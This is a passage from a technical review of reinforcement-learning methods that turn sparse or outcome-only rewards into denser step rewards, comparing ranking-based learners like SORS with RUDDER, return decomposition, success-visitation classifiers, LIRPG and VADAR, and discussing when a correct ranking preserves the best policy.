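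These experiments used a curiosity reward, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states whether or not they help with the task. A reward learned from rankings is meant to reflect the task, so it should need less correction, and cancelling it completely would discard more useful information. Under PBIM or GRM, the learned reward adds zero to the total reward of every complete trajectory, so the learned ranking can affect only the timing of the feedback. ADOPS preserves more of the ranking, so it looks better suited to a ranked reward, provided the agent succeeds often enough to estimate values under the original reward.

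## The case for other ways of making the reward dense

A ranking records which of two returns was higher but not by how much. Some researchers consider this wasteful because the environment already supplies the returns themselves. Others doubt that whole trajectories are the right thing to compare. They look for feedback in the individual steps of successful runs or in the subgoals an agent completes.

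### Paying out changes in the predicted return

Return decomposition learns step rewards that add up to the return itself. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained an LSTM, a network that carries a memory along a sequence, to predict an episode's final return at every step. The reward for each step is the change in this prediction. In the key-and-door task, a successful episode might look like this:

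| Event | Predicted final return | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent picks up the key | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Agent reaches the door | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Agent opens the door | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The rewards add up to 1, the original return. If the agent runs out of time at the door instead, the prediction falls from 0.80 to 0, so the last step gets −0.80 and the total is 0.

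When the last prediction is wrong, RUDDER adds the error back as a final correction. Every trajectory then keeps its original return, so every policy keeps its average return. The best policies therefore stay the same however poor the predictions are, even in environments with random outcomes, which the theorem behind SORS does not cover. The guarantee assumes γ = 1, because with discounting a reward is worth more if it arrives earlier.

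With γ = 1, potential-based shaping gives the same rewards as RUDDER if the potential is the current prediction of the episode's return and drops to zero when the episode ends. RUDDER learns this potential from complete episodes and lets it depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

Good predictions make learning faster. If they equal the policy's true action values, the expected reward from later steps is always zero, and the agent can value an action by averaging the reward that comes right after it. But a network can predict the return well without crediting the right steps. If the final state shows an open door, the network can predict success from that state alone, without using the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by feeding the LSTM the differences between successive steps, so that a late input does not summarize the earlier ones.

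In one of RUDDER's test tasks, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening exponentially faster than standard value-learning methods and potential-based shaping with three potentials. The researchers designed this task to expose the weaknesses of the alternatives, so their experiments on 52 Atari games are a better guide to how useful RUDDER is in general.

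On Atari, adding RUDDER to PPO led to faster learning in 32 of 52 games and higher final scores in 29, though chance could easily produce a 29 to 23 split. The gains were much clearer in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, since training the LSTM takes extra time. They add that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences and that prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

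### Fitting the return from a random sample of steps

A simpler form of return decomposition replaces the LSTM with an ordinary reward network. The network predicts a reward for each step, and the loss is the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the actual return. Using the single label from a 1,000-step episode, its return, therefore requires computing 1,000 rewards.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, estimate the sum from a random sample instead. For an episode of T steps and a sample of K of them, the loss is

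(R(τ) − (T/K) Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where the sum runs over the sampled steps only. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps has a return of 3,000, and the network's rewards for 64 sampled steps add up to 180. Scaling up by 1,000/64 gives an estimated return of 2,812.5, which is 187.5 too low. Training then raises the rewards of the sampled steps.

Sampling also changes what the network learns. When rewards vary a lot within an episode, the estimate depends heavily on which steps the program draws, which increases the loss. Ren and colleagues proved that the average loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus a penalty on the variance of the rewards within each trajectory. The penalty disappears when K = T. With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, it is so strong that the best solution gives each step the average return per step of the trajectories that contain it. This is essentially IRCR, an older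 method that spreads each trajectory's return evenly over its steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) therefore places randomized return decomposition between IRCR and full least-squares fitting.

The penalty is useful because, with only one return per 1,000 steps, many sets of step rewards fit the data equally well. Regression and ranking both have this problem, and preferring smooth rewards is one way to choose among the solutions.

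Ren and colleagues tested the method on MuJoCo locomotion tasks in which the agent received its whole return at the last step. They ran each task 30 times with samples of 64 steps. The method generally learned faster and reached better final policies than RUDDER, IRCR and two other ways of learning an extra reward. None of these baselines learned its reward from rankings. In most tasks, the method also outperformed a version without the variance penalty. Sampling more steps made a clear difference only on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

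### What the size of a return adds

Suppose one task has three trajectories with returns of 1, 2 and 100, and another has three with returns of 1, 2 and 3. Pairwise comparisons give the same labels in both tasks, so a ranking loss cannot distinguish them. If the three learned returns start at the same value and can move freely, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps them evenly spaced in both tasks. A regression loss pulls the highest learned return towards 100 in the first task and towards 3 in the second.

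A ranking doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another, which matters when the agent has to make a trade-off. Suppose the first trajectory collected one coin, the second two coins and the third a treasure chest. The agent should give up ten coins for the chest if the chest is worth 100 coins, but not if it is worth 3. The three trajectories rank the same in both cases, so the ranking doesn't determine which choice is right.

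More comparisons can help, because the learned return is a sum of step rewards. If a trajectory with 50 coins ranks below the one with the chest, the chest must be worth more than 50 coins. But the agent has to collect 50 coins first, while regression can learn the chest's value from one return. Size also matters when outcomes depend on chance. A gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 1 averages 10.9, which is better than a certain 2. Replacing the 100 with 3 keeps the outcomes in the same order but lowers the average to 1.2, so the certain 2 is better.

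The standard PPO setup keeps only the sign of each reward, so it treats a reward of 1,000 the same as a reward of 1. In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead divided each reward by the largest one so far. This preserved differences in size, which let the agent learn that a large delayed reward was worth waiting for.

Ranking is safer than regression when some returns are badly wrong. Suppose a simulator fault produced the return of 100 and the true return was 3. The ranking is still correct. A regression network that predicts 2 for all three trajectories has squared errors of 1, 0 and 9,604, so almost all of the training signal comes from the faulty return. The network then raises the rewards for that trajectory's steps and for similar steps elsewhere. Capping the returns would limit the damage but also discard some of the information that regression is supposed to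 use.

Small measurement errors can favour regression over ranking. If two trajectories have true returns of 1.00 and 1.01 and the measurements are typically off by 0.1, their measured order is almost random. The ranking loss still gives that label as much weight as a comparison between returns of 1 and 100, whereas the regression targets are off by only about 0.1.

Ranking discards the size of returns, but this hardly matters for a pass/fail reward without discounting, since every return is 0 or 1 and its size adds no information beyond its rank. With graded returns the lost information is a real concern, but existing experiments do not show how much it affects performance. Minoshima and Arai's ranked reward outperformed randomized return decomposition on delayed MuJoCo tasks, and IMAP performed about as well as TAR², which divides up the return, but in both comparisons the methods differed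 in more than their loss functions.

### Comparing the steps of successful and failed runs

With a pass/fail reward, a program can skip the comparison of trajectories and ask which steps are more common in successes than in failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do this with a classifier. They sort episodes into successes and failures, draw equal numbers of steps from each group, and train the classifier to recognise which group a step came from. If f(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step came from a success, the agent's reward is

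r(s, a) = outcome reward + λ clip(log [f(s, a) / (1 − f(s, a))])

The ratio inside the logarithm estimates how much more often the step occurs in successes than in failures. If the agent picks up the key three times as often in successes as in failures, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. The logarithm is 0 for a step that is equally common in both and negative for a step that is more common in failures. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β. In the main simulated experiments, β was 20 and λ was 0.05, so picking up the key would add about 0.055 to the reward, and no step could add or subtract more than 1. The classifier keeps learning from new episodes, so the reward adapts as the agent finds new ways to succeed.

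Tsao and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. If a move leaves the agent unable to open the door in time, no successful episode can contain that move at that time step, so it and every later step get the lowest possible reward, −λβ. If another move keeps success possible, none of its steps can score lower than that, and the agent can still collect 1 for opening the door. The best policy therefore never makes the losing move. The result holds for any collection of past episodes, but the proof assumes exact counts for each time step, a fixed time limit and no discounting.

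The guarantee covers only the best policies, and the new reward may misrank the rest. An agent that waits in states common to many successes and misses the deadline by one step may collect more reward than one that succeeds by an unfamiliar route. Some policies that are optimal for the original task may stop being optimal, because the new reward is higher on familiar routes even when every route succeeds. The experiments depart from the theorem by discounting rewards and using one classifier for all time steps. Adding the time step to the classifier's input did not improve the results on average.

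Tsao and colleagues mostly used the reward to improve robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. This gave the classifier some successes to start from:

- On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the initial policy succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. With the new reward, average success rose above 80% in all three kitchen scenes.
- On three RoboCasa tasks, which involve moving objects from a counter to a cabinet, success reached about 90%. None of the other rewards led to any improvement.
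- On four tasks with π₀, a 3.3-billion-parameter model that controls robots from images and instructions, the agent needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success as with the outcome reward alone.
- On a real WidowX arm, the agent reached over 80% success at putting corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the outcome reward alone, it failed to improve on the first two tasks.

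The robot-arm results are impressive because the theorem requires objects to move in a perfectly repeatable way, and real objects don't. But each point on the learning curves averages only 20 attempts, so a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

SORS was one of the weaker baselines on LIBERO and RoboCasa, but Tsao and colleagues added its reward to the outcome reward, so the comparison does not test SORS as a replacement for the original reward. Their version also labels ties arbitrarily, and on a task that starts with a 2% success rate, about 96% of random pairs are ties between two failures. Success visitation matching avoids this problem by drawing equally from successes and failures, and it needed this balance to learn effectively on three of the seven tasks in one kitchen scene. Discarding ties might close some of the gap between SORS and the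 stronger methods.

Learning from failures also helped. In a simulated task of picking up a can, the agent learned more slowly when successful trajectories were mixed into the failure group. But in experiments that began with 200 successful demonstrations and an untrained policy, the method did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrations, regardless of the outcome. When the agent starts with plenty of good examples and almost always fails, the two methods train their classifiers on nearly the same data.

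### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

A reward can fit the returns or rankings well and still be hard to learn from. LIRPG, introduced in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), therefore trains the extra reward based on how it affects the agent's learning. It first updates the policy using the sum of the original and extra rewards. It then calculates how a small change in the extra reward would have changed that update, and adjusts the extra reward in the direction that would have raised the original return. For example, if a larger reward for picking up the key would lead the updated policy to open the door more often, LIRPG increases that reward.

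LIRPG improved learning in all 15 Atari games its developers tried and in four of five MuJoCo tasks with rewards delayed by 20 steps. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, however, it learned less efficiently than randomized return decomposition because it needs fresh experience from the current policy.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a given extra reward and learn how much to trust it in each situation:

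r_total(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

Here f is the extra reward and z is a learned weight, which can be negative. The policy maximises the total reward, while the program adjusts z to increase the original return. This is called bi-level optimisation because one optimisation problem contains another. It offers a way to choose λ when adding a learned reward to the original, though Hu and colleagues did not test it on a reward learned from rankings.

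The experiments included deliberately bad rewards. In cart-pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, the extra reward penalised moves that straightened the pole. Agents that simply added this reward performed poorly throughout training. With continuous actions, two of the three versions of the new method learned negative weights and kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what PPO achieved without the misleading reward. When the extra reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked even better. Separate weights for different states were useful when the reward was helpful on one side and harmful on the other.

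Like ranking, LIRPG and the method of Hu and colleagues have no signal to learn from until the agent has produced trajectories with different original returns.

### Training the critic on subgoals

In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that better training for the critic, the network that estimates action values, matters more than a denser reward for the policy. They split a long task into subgoals. In one simulated kitchen task, the robot must lift a pan, put it in the sink, lift a sponge, put the sponge in the pan and turn on the tap. For every step, the critic learns a separate value for each subgoal, based on a reward of −1 until the robot completes that subgoal and a small positive reward afterwards. Early steps are far from turning on the tap but close to lifting the pan, so the critic gets a learning signal long before the robot completes the whole task.

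The policy maximises a weighted sum of these values. By default, the sum leaves out the current subgoal and includes the later ones, which the robot can't reach without completing the current one. This discourages shortcuts that cause trouble later. In a tea-making task, robots trained only on the current subgoal sometimes put the kettle where it left no room for the mug. The policy doesn't need the current subgoal as an input, so the robot can run without a subgoal detector after training.

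Two experiments support the emphasis on the critic. In the first, the policy used only the value of the final subgoal, while the critic still trained on all of them. This substantially outperformed training on the final reward alone in the long kitchen tasks. In the second, an ordinary critic trained on the sum of the subgoal rewards. The agent failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks, even though its reward was denser than the original.

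#### The comparison with ranked rewards

Saxena and colleagues also trained a ranked reward, much as SORS does, and used it in place of the environment's reward. They compared the two methods on nine simulated manipulation tasks, using the same underlying learning algorithm for both on each task.

VADAR outperformed the ranked reward overall, with the largest gains on the three long kitchen tasks, where episodes can last 1,200 steps. It was the only method to converge on loading a dishwasher. On soaking the pan, its success rate was nearly twice that of the strongest baseline, which trains the critic on the current subgoal, so the ranked reward reached at most a little over half of VADAR's rate. Saxena and colleagues plot the ranked reward's success rates without giving exact figures, which makes it less certain how far it trailed on the other tasks.

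The ranked reward had the advantage of extra data. A network trained only on successful demonstrations could not recognise failures, so the researchers trained the ranked reward on about 500 trajectories per task, including runs from early, midway and late in the training of a successful policy. This requirement is awkward in practice because someone must already have trained such a policy. VADAR did not need this mixture and started from about 150 demonstrations on the long kitchen tasks.

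The most reliable way to rank the trajectories was simply by success or failure. Three finer signals worked less well:

| Signal for ranking trajectories | Problem |
|---|---|
| Sum of the values that a successful policy's value function gives to the states | The values were poor estimates in states that the successful policy rarely visits |
| Discounted sum of the sparse reward | The result depended on the policy that produced the trajectory, which made the step rewards noisy |
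| Sum of a separate dense reward | It favoured longer trajectories |

The second signal is essentially the one SORS uses. Summing the third over an episode can rank episodes wrongly. If every step earns a positive reward, a slow episode of 300 steps at 0.5 each totals 150 and outranks a fast one of 200 steps at 0.6 each, which totals 120.

VADAR receives information about subgoals at every training step, which is an important advantage over the main ranked baseline, which receives only whether each trajectory succeeded. In the main experiments, the simulator detects when the robot has lifted the pan above a certain height or placed it in the sink, and the researchers specify which subgoals must come first. A vision-language model can also provide the subgoal information. When Gemini 3.6 Flash judged the intermediate subgoals from camera images in the pan task, VADAR learned somewhat more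 slowly at first but reached a similar final success rate.

To make the comparison fairer, Saxena and colleagues trained a separate ranked reward for each subgoal and combined these rewards with VADAR's default weights. This version did worse than VADAR on all four tasks. When soaking the pan, it learned faster than VADAR at first but ended lower. It never improved on its starting policy when making tea or loading the dishwasher. When hanging a tool on a frame, it learned more slowly and levelled off below VADAR. The researchers suggest that small errors in the learned rewards add up over long episodes.

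The comparison controls for the subgoal information but not for the critic. The ranked version combined its subgoal rewards into one number before training an ordinary critic, while VADAR learned a separate value for each subgoal. An ordinary critic had also failed on the harder kitchen tasks when it trained on the sum of the exact subgoal rewards, so errors in the ranked rewards may not fully explain why the ranked version did worse than VADAR. Training VADAR's critic on the separate ranked rewards would distinguish the effect of those errors from the effect of the critic.

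## Does the same ranking guarantee the same best policy?

Memarian and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, a learned reward that ranks every trajectory in the same order as the original reward has the same best policies. When outcomes involve chance, a learned reward can rank every trajectory correctly and still make the wrong action look best.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action always returns 1, while the risky action returns 0 or 3 with equal odds. A learned reward gives the same outcomes returns of 0, 1 and 1.5:

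| | Original return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action fails | 0 | 0 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action succeeds | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the risky action | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order. But the risky action is better under the original reward (1.5 versus 1), while the safe action is better under the learned reward (1 versus 0.75). An agent that optimises the learned reward perfectly therefore chooses the safe action and earns a third less of the original reward than it could. Comparing the three outcomes again would not reveal the mistake, because the learned reward already ranks them correctly.

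Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal odds, and the safe action gives 0. The gamble is better if a win gives 11 but not if it gives 9, although the outcomes rank the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues explain this by distinguishing ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, from cardinal utility, which also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Expected return is a probability-weighted average, so it depends on those gaps.

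The same problem arises in the key-and-door task if there is a risky shortcut. If the shortcut lets the agent open the door on the 20th step, for a return of 0.83, but traps it 10% of the time, its average return is 0.74. That is higher than the 0.68 from a reliable route that takes 40 steps. But if the learned returns are 0 for failure, 1 for the slow route and 1.1 for the fast one, the shortcut averages only 0.99, so the agent takes the slow route.

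In a pass/fail task without discounting, the same ranking guarantees the same best policy if trajectories that tie under the original reward also tie under the learned one. Every failure then has the same learned return f, every success has the same higher return s, and a policy's expected learned return is f + (s − f) × its chance of success. This is highest for the policy that succeeds most often, which is also the best policy under the original reward.

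Methods that discard ties don't have this protection. Suppose the learned return is 1 for a success, 0.9 for a near miss and −5 for a clear failure, so every success still ranks above every failure. A policy that succeeds half the time and fails clearly otherwise averages −2, while one that always ends in a near miss averages 0.9. When outcomes are partly random, discarding ties can therefore make a policy that never succeeds look best.

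### What comparisons reveal about a reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much a learner could find out about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds. For each kind, they asked which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. A learner cannot detect such a change, so it may end up with either version of the reward. Leaving aside rewards for steps that can never occur, they found the following:

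| Data | Changes that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Numerical returns of full trajectories | Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the start |
| Bradley–Terry choices between full trajectories | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Bradley–Terry choices between segments of any length | None |
| Exact order of segments of any length | Multiplying the reward by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that keep the order of the step rewards and leave zeros at zero |
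| Exact order of full trajectories | At least potential-based shaping with equal starting potentials and multiplication by a positive number |
| Exact order of average returns | Potential-based shaping with equal starting potentials and multiplication by a positive number |

If an agent only needs an optimal policy, its reward function can change in any way that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number both do this, so Bradley–Terry choices and the order of average returns contain enough information to identify an optimal policy. The exact order of trajectories generally does not, because a change that only preserves the order of step rewards can alter the best policy. Skalse and colleagues call such data "insufficient in stochastic environments".

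How tightly a correct ranking constrains the reward depends on the environment. Suppose the agent chooses between the safe action and the gamble twice per episode, with no discounting. Two safe choices return 2, while a win and a loss return 3. The learned reward gives 0 for a loss, 1 for the safe action and 1.5 for a win, so these episodes total 2 and 1.5, and the pair is now ranked wrongly. Any step reward that ranks the pair correctly must give a win and a loss together more than two safe choices, which makes the gamble better on average. Ranking long episodes that mix many outcomes can therefore recover much of the information about the relative sizes of rewards, provided the learner sees the right comparisons.

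The learning algorithm matters too. Skalse and colleagues proved that fewer changes to the reward leave the best policy the same when training includes a bonus for varied behaviour, as in soft actor-critic. If two actions return 1 and 0 and the bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. Tripling both returns raises this to 95%. Memarian and colleagues' theorem is about ordinary optimal policies, so it doesn't strictly cover the policies that soft actor-critic aims for, even in a deterministic environment. Some versions of soft actor-critic adjust the bonus's weight automatically, which can offset a change in the scale of the returns but not in their relative spacing.

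### Why exact labels carry less information than noisy ones

A judge who makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model is more informative than one who never makes them, because the mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows. Such a judge would prefer the successful gamble to the safe action 88% of the time, because their returns differ by 2, and the safe action to the failed gamble 73% of the time, because those returns differ by 1. The logarithms of the odds are exactly 2 and 1, so a learner could recover the differences in return from enough repeated choices.

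Labels taken from the original returns contain no such mistakes, so they would be the same if a successful gamble returned 1.1 instead of 3. SORS applies the Bradley–Terry loss to labels that the Bradley–Terry model did not generate, so the gaps it learns come from other things, such as limits on the network's output and the mix of pairs in the data.

Suppose those limits keep the learned returns of the three outcomes between −2 and 2. Since the gamble succeeds half the time, the safe action is compared with successes and failures equally often, and the loss is lowest when the learned returns are −2 for failure, 0 for the safe action and 2 for success. The gamble averages 0, the same as the safe action, however much a success is really worth. Flipping some labels at random would not help, because the error rate would be the same for small and large gaps between true returns.

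Labels can also look noisy because the environment is random. Suppose the gamble returns 3 with a 40% chance, so it averages 1.2 and is still the better choice. If the episode ends before the result shows up in a state, a reward network that takes only states and actions as input must give successes and failures the same return. The safe action wins 60% of the comparisons and the labels don't record by how much each trajectory wins, so the network learns to prefer the safe action.

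Knox and colleagues propose that preferences should depend on regret, the total amount by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. A judge who goes by regret prefers a good decision with an unlucky outcome to a bad decision with a lucky one. They prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify the best policies even if the judge makes no mistakes and outcomes are random. This doesn't help a method that gets its labels from the environment, because computing regret requires the optimal value function, which the agent is trying to learn.

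They also give an example of ranking failing in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can end the episode immediately with a reward of −3, or end it in two steps that each have the same negative reward. If the reward per step is −1, the longer route is better, with a return of −2. If it is −2, the longer route is worse, with a return of −4. Comparing single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because −1 and −2 are both better than −3, but comparing complete routes gives different labels. Ranking short segments correctly is therefore not enough to apply the theorem, even in a deterministic environment.

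### Orderings that no step reward can match

Total-order equivalence also assumes that some reward for individual steps can produce the required order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that such a reward does not always exist. In their example, an agent passes through two states and chooses action 1 or 2 in each. The task is to choose each action exactly once, so the sequences 1–2 and 2–1 are good, and 1–1 and 2–2 are bad.

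Together, the two good sequences contain both actions in the first state and both in the second, and so do the two bad ones. Any step reward that depends only on the state and action therefore gives both pairs the same total return, so it cannot rank both good sequences above both bad ones. If the training data compares each good sequence equally often with each bad one, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all four returns are equal, so the network learns nothing about the task.

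The difficulty disappears if the second state includes the first action, because the reward can then depend on both actions. For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give a linear program that, in polynomial time, finds a step reward matching a given order or shows that none exists.

This matters less than it might seem for a learner like SORS. If the original reward depends only on the current state and action, it is itself a step reward that produces the right ranking. The delayed MuJoCo tasks are also fairly safe, because their totals are sums of hidden step rewards. The risk is greatest when a program scores the whole episode using information that the state doesn't include, such as whether a robot has used each of two tools exactly once.

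The later paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) gives a complete account of which preferences a step reward can express when outcomes are random, under certain assumptions about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes. As Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the standard conditions for choosing by expected utility) and a fifth axiom about time. Roughly, delaying two outcomes by one step must shrink the difference in their value by the discount factor.

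One of the four axioms, continuity, rules out absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops this axiom and identifies preferences that need a reward with two components, the second of which only breaks ties in the first. For example, a driver might refuse any added risk of a crash, however much speed it gained. A ranking of single trajectories would not distinguish this driver from one who strongly dislikes crashes but would accept a small added risk for enough speed, since both could rank the trajectories the same way.

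### Can better comparisons close the gap?

Many benchmarks, including the MuJoCo tasks, are nearly deterministic, so the safe-or-risky problem hardly arises in them. This is a fair defence of ranking's results on those benchmarks, but it also makes the results little evidence of how ranking performs in random environments. If a company trains a robot in a deterministic simulator and then uses it on a slippery floor, the spacing of the returns may start to matter only after training.

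Another option is to rank policies by their average return instead of ranking single trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0 or crash for −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so it beats staying parked. If a crash returned −100, the policy would average −1 and parking would be better. The three single trajectories rank the same in both cases, but the order of the policy and parking changes.

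Muslimani and colleagues use such comparisons to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences, not to train one. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose a reward that produced a good policy 41% more often with the measure than without it. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues suggests that average comparisons could also work for training, since an optimal policy stays optimal under the reward changes they fail to detect.

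Averages take more episodes to collect. In the safe-or-risky example, the gamble's return has a standard deviation of 1.5, and its average is only 0.5 above that of the safe action. After 36 tries, the gamble's observed average would be higher about 97% of the time, but after a single try its return would be higher only half the time. A program that has measured these averages could also fit their values directly instead of reducing them to a ranking.

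Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from ordinal comparisons alone, because they don't show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that a small amount of numerical feedback can largely make up for this missing information. It cites a voting result in which the number of numerical questions needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. People find numerical feedback hard to give, but an environment that computes returns already provides it. Adding a modest regression term to the ranking loss therefore looks like an easy safeguard in random environments, though it would bring back some of regression's sensitivity to badly wrong returns.

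### When a higher learned return means a higher original return

A learned reward doesn't have to preserve the best policy to be useful. It may be enough that each update that raises the learned return also raises the original one. Bui and colleagues give conditions for this in an appendix to the IMAP paper. Let J be a policy's average original return and Ĵ its average learned return. The two must lie close to a straight line:

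|Ĵ − (aJ + b)| ≤ ε

Here a is a positive number, b is any constant and ε is the largest error allowed. The condition has to hold only for the policy before the update and the policy after it, with the same a and b. It then follows that

a × (gain in J) ≥ (gain in Ĵ) − 2ε

If a is 1, ε is 0.03 and the average learned return rises by 0.10, the average original return must rise by at least 0.04. If ε is 0.06 instead, the bound doesn't guarantee any gain. The full result in the appendix also subtracts terms for errors in the agents' separate reward signals and for the size of the update.

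The safe-or-risky example fails this test. Moving from the gamble to the safe action raises the average learned return by 0.25 but lowers the average original return by 0.5. Fitting both points to a line with any positive slope a requires 2ε to be at least 0.25 + 0.5a, which is always more than the learned gain. In the undiscounted pass/fail task with ties respected, every policy lies exactly on a line, so ε is zero.

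Bui and colleagues acknowledge that good ranking does not establish this kind of calibration. A developer can still use their condition as a practical check by running several policies, plotting their average learned returns against their average original returns, and seeing whether the points lie near a rising line. Policies found later in training may not lie near that line, even if the tested ones do.

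### What learning from outcomes costs

Even when the feedback contains enough information, an agent may need a great many episodes to extract it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that explores an environment and sees only a numerical outcome at the end of each episode, whose expected value is the sum of hidden step rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

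C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, where ε is now the tolerated shortfall in average return. H is the number of steps per episode, d measures the complexity of the functions that the agent must learn, and C measures how hard it is to cover the states and actions that different policies reach. Halving the tolerated shortfall quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of the episodes multiplies it by eight. The bound is only about H times larger than a comparable one for an agent that sees every step reward.

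*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. If the data covers the relevant behaviour well, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with episode length.

These encouraging results don't cover every task. Chen and colleagues also constructed a family of two-step problems in which the number of episodes an agent needs grows with d² if it sees step rewards, but exponentially with d if it sees only outcomes. Outcome feedback can therefore be very inefficient even when episodes are very short.

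Unlike SORS, their algorithm fits the step rewards and the value function together, and favours combinations that predict a high return, so that the agent explores promising behaviour. They show that if an algorithm fits the reward first and then explores based on that fit, the agent can get stuck where it collects no informative data, and more episodes don't help. SORS also fits its reward separately, but it explores differently, so the result suggests a risk in the design but doesn't prove that SORS gets stuck. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also learns step rewards and values jointly, but from a fixed dataset.

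In deterministic environments, Chen and colleagues can drop the separate reward model. They compute each step's reward from value functions, much as IMAP does, and fit the sum of these rewards to the outcome. This method needs weaker assumptions and is much simpler to optimise.

The main result extends to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same bound apart from logarithmic factors and a constant. The constant depends on how consistently the judge picks the better trajectory. A program that labels pairs by their original returns is perfectly consistent, so the bound does not apply to it. In the one-choice gamble, the agent could not learn which action is better from any number of such labels.

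## Do rankings show which steps mattered?

A learned reward can rank every trajectory correctly and still give the agent no help during the trajectory, because comparisons constrain only the sum of a trajectory's rewards, and many different sets of step rewards have the same sum.

### Two rewards with the same ranking

Here are two possible rewards for the key-and-door task, without discounting:

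| Event | Door reward | Key reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the key | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent opens the door | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time runs out while the agent holds the key | 0 | −0.5 |

Under both rewards, an episode totals 1 if the agent opens the door and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it takes the key. So neither rankings of complete episodes nor their numerical returns can distinguish the two rewards. The rewards differ by a potential-based shaping term, and Skalse and colleagues proved that such a term can't be identified from the order of full trajectories.

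*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Both rewards in the table have the same best policies. But which one the network finds matters when the learned reward is meant to speed up learning, because the door reward is the original sparse reward, and an agent that trains on it learns no faster than before.

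Whether rankings show which steps mattered depends partly on which trajectories the agent has produced. Let k be the learned reward for picking up the key and d the learned reward for opening the door, with 0 for everything else. If the agent opened the door in every episode where it took the key, only the sum k + d affects the loss, so any split of that sum between k and d fits equally well. A near miss, where the agent takes the key but doesn't open the door, helps to separate the two. Ranking a success above a near miss requires d to be positive, and ranking a success above an episode without the key requires k + d to be positive. Both conditions still hold if k is −0.5 and d is 1, which would punish the agent for picking up the key.

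Gradient descent that starts from zero learns a positive k. Comparing a success with an episode without the key raises k and d equally. Comparing a success with a near miss raises only d, because both episodes contain the key. So k keeps rising, though more slowly than d. The labels would have allowed a negative k, so the useful reward comes from how the network trains. If the program also trains on ties between failures, as SORS does, those ties move k back towards zero.

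A neural network also generalises between similar states. If successful agents spend many steps carrying the key, the network may learn to reward carrying it in positions that no successful agent has visited. This works only if the state shows whether the agent holds the key, and if the stored trajectories include successes and failures that share only some steps. It can still fail if an irrelevant feature separates successes from failures more easily than the key does.

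### Before the first success

If the agent has never succeeded, the network has nothing to generalise from. Devidze (2024) criticises both SORS and LIRPG on these grounds in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

Devidze also objects that SORS is vulnerable to distractions because it ignores the size of returns. If the only reward the agent has found is 0.01, the trajectories that collected it rank above all others.

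ExploRS, a method that Devidze developed with Kamalaruban and Singla, adds a bonus for exploration:

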